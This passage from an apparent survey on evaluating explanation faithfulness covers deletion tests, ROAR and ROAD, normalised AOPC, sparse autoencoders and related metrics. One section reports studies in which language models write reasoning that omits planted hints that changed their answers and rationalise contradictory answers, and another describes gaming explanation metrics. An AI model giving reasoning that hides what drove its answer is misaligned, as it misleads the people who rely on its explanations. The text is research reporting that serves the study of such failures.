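A good attribution makes the probability fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which roughly means that 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognising the bird. That reading is exact only if the probability drops from 1 to 0 all at once, and a slow decline can produce the same area.

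The insertion test reverses this process by starting from a blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. Researchers who work on text use two similar scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed (high is good), and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain (low is good). The average fall over all the removal steps is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

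Petsiuk and colleagues had a good reason to leave people out of the test. Earlier evaluations often compared an attribution with a box that someone had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful attribution highlights the road and scores poorly against the box. A deletion test uses only the model's outputs, so it can score that attribution highly.

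### The baseline value can decide the winner

We can run the whole test by hand on the lender's formula from earlier. The refused applicant earns 40, owes 30 and has missed three payments, which gives a risk of 36. Explainer A ranks missed payments first, then debt, then income, which is SHAP's order. Explainer B ranks debt first and missed payments second.

Suppose the evaluator replaces each feature with the average applicant's value (50, 20 and 1). With A's ranking, the risk goes from 36 to 30, then 25, then 23. These are drops of 6, 11 and 13 from the original risk, an average of 10. With B's ranking, the first drop is only 5. But if the evaluator replaces each feature with zero, the risk goes to 27, 12 and 20 with A's ranking and to 21, 12 and 20 with B's, so B's ranking now gives the larger first drop.

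| Ranking | Average fall, baseline of averages | Average fall, baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed payments, debt, income | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| B: debt, missed payments, income | 9.7 | 18.3 |

A wins when the baseline is the average applicant, and B wins when it is someone with no income, no debt and no missed payments. Each ranking is correct for its own comparison. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline, so the evaluation card for this test, completed in a later section, has to state the baseline.

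The formula defines the risk at zero income, but a learned model's output there may not have been shaped by any data. Suppose a second model agrees with the formula on every real applicant but returns a risk of 60 whenever income is zero, which never happens in practice. With the baseline of zeros, the last fall under A's ranking becomes 36 − 60 = −24, and the average drops from 16.3 to 3. The lender would notice no difference between the models in use, but the same explanation scores about five times as high on the formula as on the second model.

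Images pose the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if pixels inserted onto a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they kept a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings, and their aim was "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That aim is awkward for a test of faithfulness, because a grey patch could fool a classifier quickly even if the pixels underneath it had not mattered much.

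### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy by removing information or by making the images unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent on the original images to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. A new network, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, classified 63.53 percent correctly. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so lost information cannot explain most of the original network's drop in accuracy.

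Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds on this result. The evaluator removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. Hooker and colleagues checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ran it with and without retraining, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve useless features had been removed.

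In ROAR tests on three image collections, three popular explainers identified important pixels no better than a random ranking did. These were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which all work backwards through the network from its output. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better than random. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages such estimates, did worse than a single estimate.

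The retrained network is not the one that the explainer explained, which Hooker and colleagues accept as a limitation. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very probably were informative to the original model. The inference is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose the lender's model relies on missed payments, and an explainer correctly reports this. The evaluator deletes missed payments and retrains, and the new model uses debt instead, because the two mostly go together in the lender's data. Accuracy hardly changes, so a faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues would look for a sudden fall in accuracy later, once all the redundant features have gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the redundant features the original model used.

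### Making the gaps harder to see

A less obvious objection is that the shape or position of the deleted region can itself reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and the evaluator deletes it. The retrained network can still answer correctly from which side the hole is on, so accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

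To find out how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the holes, with no image content. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy with the shapes from one explainer, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

Their fix, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours are each weighted 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the evaluator solves for all the missing values together. A network trained to detect replaced pixels had an error rate of almost zero when they were filled with a fixed colour, but did much worse with ROAD's replacements.

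Rong and colleagues then compared two versions of the test, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. If both measure faithfulness, they should rank explainers similarly. Across eight explainers, the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and 0.61 with the less visible replacement. With the less visible replacement, retraining also made little difference to the rankings, as those with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two versions. Evaluators could therefore skip retraining, and testing one explainer took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

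The ranking of the explainers also changed. When Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad came last among four variants of integrated gradients if the pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, but first with the new replacement. A developer who had rejected SmoothGrad because of ROAR would have been influenced partly by the shapes of the removed regions.

SmoothGrad is not necessarily the more faithful method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry attributions, and SmoothGrad's averaging makes attributions smoother. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a sign of this. Its explainer scored slightly below two others that give smoother results, and smoothing its attributions made up the difference under ROAR. Smoothing uses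 nothing from the model, so it cannot have added information about how the model works.

ROAD also depends on each pixel in a photograph resembling its neighbours. Neighbouring fields on a loan application don't resemble each other in this way, so averaging the fields next to a deleted income would not give a usable estimate of it.

### Training the model on damaged inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) recommend exposing the model to inputs with some features replaced before the test begins. They reject the usual argument for doing so, which is that a fall in a trained model's confidence on such inputs is ambiguous. In their view, the fall is unambiguous because the evaluator replaced some features and the output changed. They argue that asking how the model would have behaved if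 such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

Hase and colleagues' own argument concerns what people expect from an explanation. A reader who is told that a word was important assumes that the model learned this from data. But a classifier might be trained only on single words, each marked as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. The model's output for that symbol depends on factors such as its random starting weights, and every importance score for the model is calculated using that output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because they convey something other than what readers think they do.

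Their remedy adds a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but 50 to 95 percent of the words masked at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six text-classification datasets. The later *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss on any of 16 datasets with a similar method, and uses a statistical test to check that masked texts had become in-distribution for the model.

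Training on masked texts affected the metrics much more than it affected accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained ten models of each kind per dataset and explained 500 test cases. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best explanation found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.78 for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained on masked texts. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME for ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better), but LIME did better for models trained on masked texts (27.08 against 30.96). The ranking of explainers can therefore depend on whether the model was trained on the kind of altered input used in the evaluation.

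This remedy suits a developer who has not yet trained the final model. A lender with a model already in service would have to replace it, and the score would then apply to the replacement. The masked copies also keep their labels even when the words that justified those labels are gone, so the training rewards guessing from fragments, which an ordinary model had no reason to learn. Hase and colleagues warn that the random starting point may still have some influence.

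In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) keep the original model in use and train only a copy of it on randomly masked inputs. The same copy is used for every explainer, so its training cannot leak information about any one of them, and there is no need to retrain for each explainer as in ROAR. The test also never removes more of an input than the copy saw removed in training. If an image has 1,000 pixels, the explainer marks 300 as important, and training masked up to 10 percent of each image, a test that would have removed 150 of the 300 at random now removes only 100.

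Nobody knows the correct ranking of explainers, so Zheng and colleagues created a known ranking to test the metrics against. They added increasing amounts of random error to an explainer's output, so that each version was worse than the last, and checked whether the metrics recovered that order. F-Fidelity did so better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. The ordinary deletion score sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

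This is a fair minimum requirement for a metric, but it covers only one kind of error. LIME and SHAP make different kinds of error, so a metric that detects added noise may still compare them wrongly. The training and test inputs also still differ somewhat, because random masks are scattered over the whole image, while the test removes pixels from the region the explainer selected. As with ROAR, the score comes from a different network than the one in use, though a copy with some extra training is presumably closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

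### Scores that reflect the model more than the explainer

Even if every altered input were natural, a deletion score from one model would not be comparable with a score from another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two formulas:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features equal 1, both outputs are 1, and the weights themselves are a perfect attribution. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because f₂ puts more of its weight on one feature.

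Edin and colleagues found the same thing in real language models. On one dataset, the highest score any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They list eleven studies from leading venues that compare such scores between models. Several of these studies concluded that some training method makes models easier to explain faithfully, and those conclusions may be wrong. The problem also affects anyone who monitors a deployed system. If the lender retrains its model in February and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the explanations may be as faithful as before.

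The repair is to find the lowest and highest scores possible for each input and rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The possible scores run from 0.5 to 0.75 for f₁ and from 0.35 to 0.90 for f₂. After rescaling, both perfect explanations score 1, and a raw score of 0.75, which is perfect for f₁, becomes 0.73 for f₂. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal. Twelve words have about 479 million orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues search only the most promising ones. They tested twelve language models with eight explainers and found that rescaling can change which models appear most faithfully explained.

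Rescaling puts scores on a common scale, but it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because the evaluator finds the two limits by running the model on the same damaged texts. It is therefore just as unclear as before what the scores measure.

Robustness tests have a similar weakness. They add a little noise to an image and penalise the explainer if its attribution changes much, assuming that nearly identical images should have nearly identical explanations. In one example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), noise too slight to visibly change an image caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and slightly stronger noise raised this to 85 percent. When the network's answer changes, a faithful explanation should change too. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing explanations only between images to which the network responds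 almost identically. They generate these images with a second network, which they have to train again for each image they test.

### Using only real cases

These repairs are all meant to make altered inputs less harmful, but Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) prefer not to alter inputs at all. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, they propose that an explanation's score should stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only "off-manifold", meaning on inputs unlike any that occur in the data. By this principle, an explanation must get the same score for both of the lender's models in the baseline example, which differ only for applicants with zero income.

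Their metric, AXE, works on tables of data. Suppose an explanation names missed payments and debt as the two most important reasons the model refused an applicant. The evaluator finds the stored applicants most similar to this one in those two features, ignoring all others, and looks up the model's decisions for them, so the model never has to process an invented applicant. If the model also refused most of them, the explanation has identified features that predict its decisions.

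The main argument for this approach is that people can exploit synthetic inputs. LIME and SHAP both query the model on such inputs, so a dishonest lender could deploy a system that discriminates on every real application but switches to a harmless rule whenever an input looks synthetic. The explainers would then report the harmless rule. Metrics that alter inputs can be misled in the same way. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report that AXE detected this manipulation every time. They also report that an evaluator can alter inputs in a way that makes a deletion-style metric reproduce LIME or SHAP exactly, which guarantees that explainer a perfect score.

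But a feature can predict a model's decisions without affecting them. If the lender's model used only missed payments, an explanation that named debt would still score well under AXE on the old applicants, because people with similar debts had mostly missed a similar number of payments. The same explanation would score badly on the students, who had heavy debts but no missed payments, so the lender would have to recompute the AXE score for them too.

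The on-manifold principle itself is harder to defend if the data are about to change. Before the students applied, hardly anyone in the lender's records had both heavy debts and a clean payment history, so the model's behaviour towards such people was off-manifold. A metric that deliberately ignores off-manifold behaviour won't show how the model treats them. A deletion test that sets missed payments to zero but leaves a large debt in place happens to create such an applicant. Whether an altered input is unrealistic or resembles a future case depends on where the model will be used, which none of these metrics takes into account.

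### Whether the metrics agree

Researchers have no true ranking of explainers to compare against, so they have borrowed a method from psychologists, who can't observe a trait such as intelligence directly but can at least check that their tests give consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this method to metrics that score attributions on images. They found that researchers calculate supposedly identical metrics in different ways, that these differences significantly affect the scores, and that the resulting rankings of explainers can be untrustworthy.

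Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the approach to a family of metrics that do not delete any of the input. They arrange four photographs in a square, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes. An attribution for "tabby" should fall on the two cats. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on them, and other metrics also count negative attribution.

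They then ranked eight explainers on each square and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's α. This standard measure of agreement is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For precision and a large network, ResNet50, α was 0.88 on squares of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 squares from all of ImageNet. For a smaller network, VGG11, it never reached 0.6. A metric that ranks explainers consistently for one network may therefore be much less consistent for another.

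Consistency within a metric also did not produce agreement between metrics. Fresz and colleagues saw different rankings from different metrics, and no explainer did well on all of them. One of them, B-cos, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because it hardly ever assigns negative importance. They also note that an explainer that highlighted a single pixel of a cat would get perfect scores and tell nobody anything. So a metric can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can show the same wrong weight every morning. (The squares are not entirely natural inputs either. Each photograph comes from the training data, but the network never trained on four at once.)

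Rong and colleagues suggest that one explainer may be good at finding the important pixels and another at finding the irrelevant ones, in which case two sound tests should rank them differently. But a developer who sees conflicting rankings usually cannot tell whether they reflect two real qualities or an artefact such as the shape of the area where pixels were removed.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

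When methods are published or bought on the basis of a metric, people have a reason to raise the score by any means available. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing any prediction or explanation on ordinary test inputs.

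This is possible because a whole text, a text without its key words, and the key words alone all look different. If a model can distinguish them, it can behave normally on whole texts while its confidence drops when the key words are missing and stays high when it receives only the key words. It would then have excellent scores on both metrics, regardless of how it handles whole texts. The dishonest lender's system works in the same way, but it fools the explainer instead of the metric.

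Using familiar inputs does not fully prevent such tricks. EVAL-X, another pair of metrics, scores explanations with a separate model trained on masked inputs, partly to prevent them. Hsia and colleagues inflated its scores as well, with an explainer that encodes the predicted label in its choice of words. For example, an explainer could always select the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. The evaluating model would soon learn the code, and the selected words would appear highly informative. As in the hole-shape problem, the pattern of selection reveals the label, but here the explainer is designed to do this.

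A score can fail to measure what it was meant to measure even when nobody cheats. In the study by Hase and colleagues, the strongest explainer was a search that tried up to about 1,000 candidate explanations per case and kept the one with the best score. Even trying candidates at random and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues consider this legitimate for models trained on masked texts, where they trust the metric. For ordinary models, such a search would favour whichever words leave the strangest text when removed.

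### Images with a known answer

Researchers who build their own data know which features matter. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made small grey images containing the T- and L-shaped pieces from the game Tetris, and trained networks to sort the images into two classes. An explanation should highlight the pieces and leave out the background. In the simplest of the four versions of the task, each piece had a fixed position. In another, the pieces' positions and rotations varied from image to image, and in a third, the class depended on the combination of two pieces. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or real photographs.

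Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on three types of model, using only tasks that the models solved with at least 80 percent accuracy. They compared the explainers with methods that ignore the model, such as random numbers and simple edge-detection filters. One edge filter outperformed nearly all the explainers on smoothed backgrounds, both when the pieces moved and when the class depended on a combination. Most explainers also did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, even though the networks often classified those images just as accurately.

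That last result has an interesting cause. Suppose one pixel shows a piece plus the local brightness of the background, and a neighbouring pixel shows only the brightness:

pixel 1 = piece + brightness

pixel 2 = brightness

A good model would compute pixel 1 − pixel 2, which isolates the piece. Pixel 2 by itself has no connection with the class, and statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues count it as an error if an explainer gives such a pixel any importance, because people who read explanations usually want to know which features are related to the outcome. But this model gives pixel 2 as much weight as pixel 1, so a faithful explanation has to include it, and that explanation would score lower on XAI-TRIS.

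So the benchmark doesn't directly measure faithfulness to the model, because its known answer is about the data. Clark and colleagues are open about this choice. They regard faithfulness metrics as potentially circular and acknowledge that a model may correctly use only some of the pixels in a piece. Their edge-filter result is a serious warning to a doctor who wants to use a model to learn which signs go with a disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same explainers would help a developer find out what the model is doing.

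### Planted hints in written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read that text as an explanation of the answer. The text doesn't rank features, so evaluators can't use a deletion test and add a hint to the input instead. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, and keep the cases in which the answer switches to that option. In most of those cases the hint caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

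Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. They reviewed 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

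Models trained to reason at length did better, though not well. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In relative terms, the rates were 44 percent lower for Claude and 32 percent lower for R1 on a harder set of questions than on an easier one. A rate measured on the easier questions would therefore have overestimated disclosure on the harder ones.

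Few ordinary prompts contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation, and repeated each question several times to rule out chance errors. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments must have been a rationalisation. This happened with 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

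Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning left out the cause of the answer three times in four on planted hints, while Arcuschin and colleagues detected rationalisation in about one in 2,500 pairs of ordinary questions. The two rates are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many in which nothing improper influenced the model. Their method also detects a rationalisation only if it leads to a contradiction, so it misses a model that gives consistent answers for unstated reasons. The planted-hint rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary reasoning misleads, and the rate on ordinary questions is closer to a lower limit.

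Newer models have since replaced all of these, and neither rate can be assumed to hold for a successor without a new test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, which requires neither a hint nor a contradiction. Someone still has to choose the related inputs, and an explanation that helps predict the answers to one set may not help with another.

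## Experiments that move a faithful explanation to new data

Evaluators who distrust altered inputs can instead use unaltered inputs from a different source. In the experiments below, researchers score an explanation on familiar data and then on unfamiliar data, such as homes in richer districts, sentences in French or web pages newer than the model. Researchers can compute many of these scores, like the fidelity of the lender's rule, without knowing the true outcomes.

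### House prices at unfamiliar incomes

The simplest of these experiments is the housing test from *Faithful to What?* mentioned earlier, in which a network and its linear surrogate learned from the middle 80 percent of incomes and then faced the lowest and highest tenths. The network was small, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and predicted Californian house prices. Prices are numbers, so the study cannot count matching decisions as the lender did. It defines fidelity as

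fidelity = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

Perfect imitation scores 1. A surrogate that always guessed the network's average output would score 0.

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

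(The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices.)

At high incomes, the network's error is 79 percent larger than in the middle range, but the surrogate's fidelity to the network is almost the same. The surrogate is more accurate than the network there, and this can only happen where their predictions differ. Those are the cases where it fails to explain the network, so its greater accuracy does not make it a better explanation.

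At low incomes, the network is almost as accurate as before, but the linear formula no longer describes it well. Someone who watched only fidelity would worry about low incomes, where the network still works, and overlook high incomes.

The fall to 0.289 may exaggerate the problem, because the formula divides by the variance of the network's outputs. Homes in the poorest tenth probably have similar predicted prices, which would make that variance small. For example, an average squared difference of 0.35 gives a fidelity of 0.65 if the variance is 1, but 0.29 if the variance is 0.49. The study does not report the variances, so the surrogate could be about as close to the network in dollars as it was before.

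Fidelity is a poor guide to accuracy even without a distribution shift. On a set of medical insurance costs, the study's surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, but the small part of the network's behaviour that it missed accounted for much of the network's advantage. The surrogate explained only 67 percent of the variation in costs, compared with 87 percent for the network and 78 percent for an ordinary linear model.

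### Simplified transformers and unfamiliar brackets

A surrogate can also be the original network with one part simplified. Researchers who study the inside of a network often make such a simplification and then describe the result. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these simplifications still match the original network on new kinds of input.

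The experiment used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on strings of nested brackets with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To continue "( [ ] { }" with a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which here is the first one. A transformer can do this through attention. At each position, the network compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and takes information mostly from the best matches. These transformers were tiny, with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers.

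Friedman and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the second layer to a few dimensions, chosen to capture the most variation across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who treated the four dimensions as the whole mechanism would therefore have predicted errors that the original model did not make.

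A different simplification, in which each position took information only from its single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75 percent of closing brackets right. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to do better on those strings than it did.

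The compression depends on the strings used to compute it, so recomputing it on new strings might help. The all-or-nothing attention also stopped matching the model, but it can't be fixed this way because it uses no data.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The simplified models were again less faithful on unfamiliar code, in this case more deeply nested Java and code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that need a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, and smaller where several nearby clues each suggest the next character. If that pattern holds generally, simplified models are least reliable for the exact, rule-like behaviour that researchers most want to describe.

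### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activation. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to one concept. Sparse autoencoders are the dictionary-based explainers mentioned earlier, and they rewrite an activation h in two steps:

1. An encoder converts h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
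2. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the few features that are left, as Wz + b.

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and W is the dictionary. Training adjusts both steps so that the rebuilt activation is close to h while few features are active. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 numbers, Lim and colleagues use dictionaries of 24,576 features. To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and write a label, such as "mentions of living rooms". They often have another language model write the label.

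A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing blocks from that block's input. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point.

Both methods depend heavily on the text used to build them. The labels do too, since they describe what the features respond to in the examples someone happened to look at.

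### A "living room" feature that fails in French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect a property of a text when the texts differ from those used in training. They compared two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Both used logistic regression, but the baseline was trained on the raw activations and the alternative on only the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between positive and negative examples. If features correspond to concepts, a probe built on them should be less likely to pick up incidental patterns in the training texts.

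The main tests used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Eight of them had a covariate shift, such as translating into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The feature-based probes often transferred worse than the baseline.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The feature with the matching label had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the probe also relied on irrelevant features. They used another language model to rank the probe's eight features by relevance and kept only the best, but the French AUC rose by only 0.024. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature responded more strongly to the English words than to any translation,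 and it did not respond to the French translation.

This is close to Goodman's riddle. "Mentions living rooms" and "contains the English words 'living room'" fit English texts equally well, so someone labeling the feature from English examples has no reason to choose the narrower description. The result does not show whether the feature or only its label is wrong. If Gemma has one representation of living rooms for all languages, the feature fails to capture it. If Gemma represents the English and French words separately, the feature is faithful and only its label is wrong.

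Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched the features of a Gemma 2 model for ones that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. The best features classified about 80 percent of other SQuAD questions correctly, while an ordinary linear probe classified about 90 percent correctly.

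Neither the probe nor the features transferred reliably. On short equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, the probe and several features did well. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about a named person's age, which the model can answer only if it has heard of the person, the probe did badly but a few features did considerably better. Adding more features to a probe improved its results on SQuAD, but it did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

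Heindrich and colleagues also found that the model often had features that worked for the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. As with D'Amour and colleagues' eye-pressure predictors, scores on familiar data were a weak basis for choosing among good candidates. A better search might solve this without a better dictionary, but selecting the right features would require some examples from the new setting.

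In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts from outside the training distribution. The team had hoped the autoencoders would transfer better, and partly because of this result, it made fundamental research on them a lower priority.

All these comparisons measure usefulness for one kind of task. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the property being tested, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone has chosen a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder can therefore perform worse than a probe and still describe the model faithfully. The results are stronger evidence against the offline metrics used to develop sparse autoencoders, which mostly measure how well they reconstruct activations. Kantamneni and colleagues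 compared eight designs published over about 14 months and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that the reconstruction score may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Outside language, *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) argues that most explainers for time series, such as records of energy use, work only in-distribution. Its sparse autoencoder rebuilds the series itself, rather than the model's activations, from a few features. The method assumes that the model gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. The paper reports better results than earlier explainers on eight datasets. But the autoencoder also learns its features from training data, so a new kind of series may need features that it lacks.

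In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field of explaining models through their internal mechanisms and find it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### The faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues explain a dictionary's failures on new text by the mismatch described earlier, between the directions that it covers and those that the network now uses. To measure the mismatch, they choose a number of directions r. They find the r directions in which the new activations have the most energy (average squared size) and the r main directions of the dictionary. Each set defines a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of an activation lying along those directions and drops the rest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two projections:

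Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(dictionary)‖

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap ranges from 0, when both sets span the same space, to √(2r), when the spaces they span are orthogonal.

Their first bound limits how far the main directions can turn. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over a population of activations, which records the energy in every direction. Then

‖Π(new) − Π(old)‖ ≤ (2 / γ(old)) × ‖M(new) − M(old)‖

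where γ is the drop in energy from the r-th strongest direction to the next. If the overall pattern of energy changes little, and the main directions stood out clearly to begin with, they cannot have turned far. The bound applies to the old text's main directions. If the dictionary never matched those exactly, that mismatch comes on top.

The second bound is the earlier result that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ². Let L be the average squared size of whatever a projection drops from the new activations. Then

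(γ(new) / 2) × Δ² ≤ L(dictionary) − L(best) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d) / 2) × Δ²

where L(best) is the smallest loss that any r directions can achieve, and λ₁ and λ_d are the energies in the strongest and weakest directions of the new activations. The middle term is the avoidable loss.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the dictionary covers only the horizontal direction, and the new activations have energy 9 along a line tilted by 30 degrees and energy 1 at right angles to it. The best single direction is the tilted line, which misses an energy of 1. The horizontal direction misses 9 × sin²30° + 1 × cos²30° = 3, so the avoidable loss is 2. The gap is √2 × sin 30° = 0.71, its square is 0.5, and both bounds equal (8 / 2) × 0.5 = 2. With more dimensions, the two bounds usually differ.

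The proposed repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, uses about 2,000 unlabelled inputs of the new kind:

1. Rotate the dictionary so that it spans the new main directions, changing its columns as little as possible.
2. Refit the dictionary to rebuild the new activations, with penalties for straying from the result of step 1.

The encoder doesn't change, so a given text activates the same features with the same strengths. The final calculation takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 39 minutes and 4 hours to train an explainer from scratch.

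### Whether closing the gap restores faithfulness

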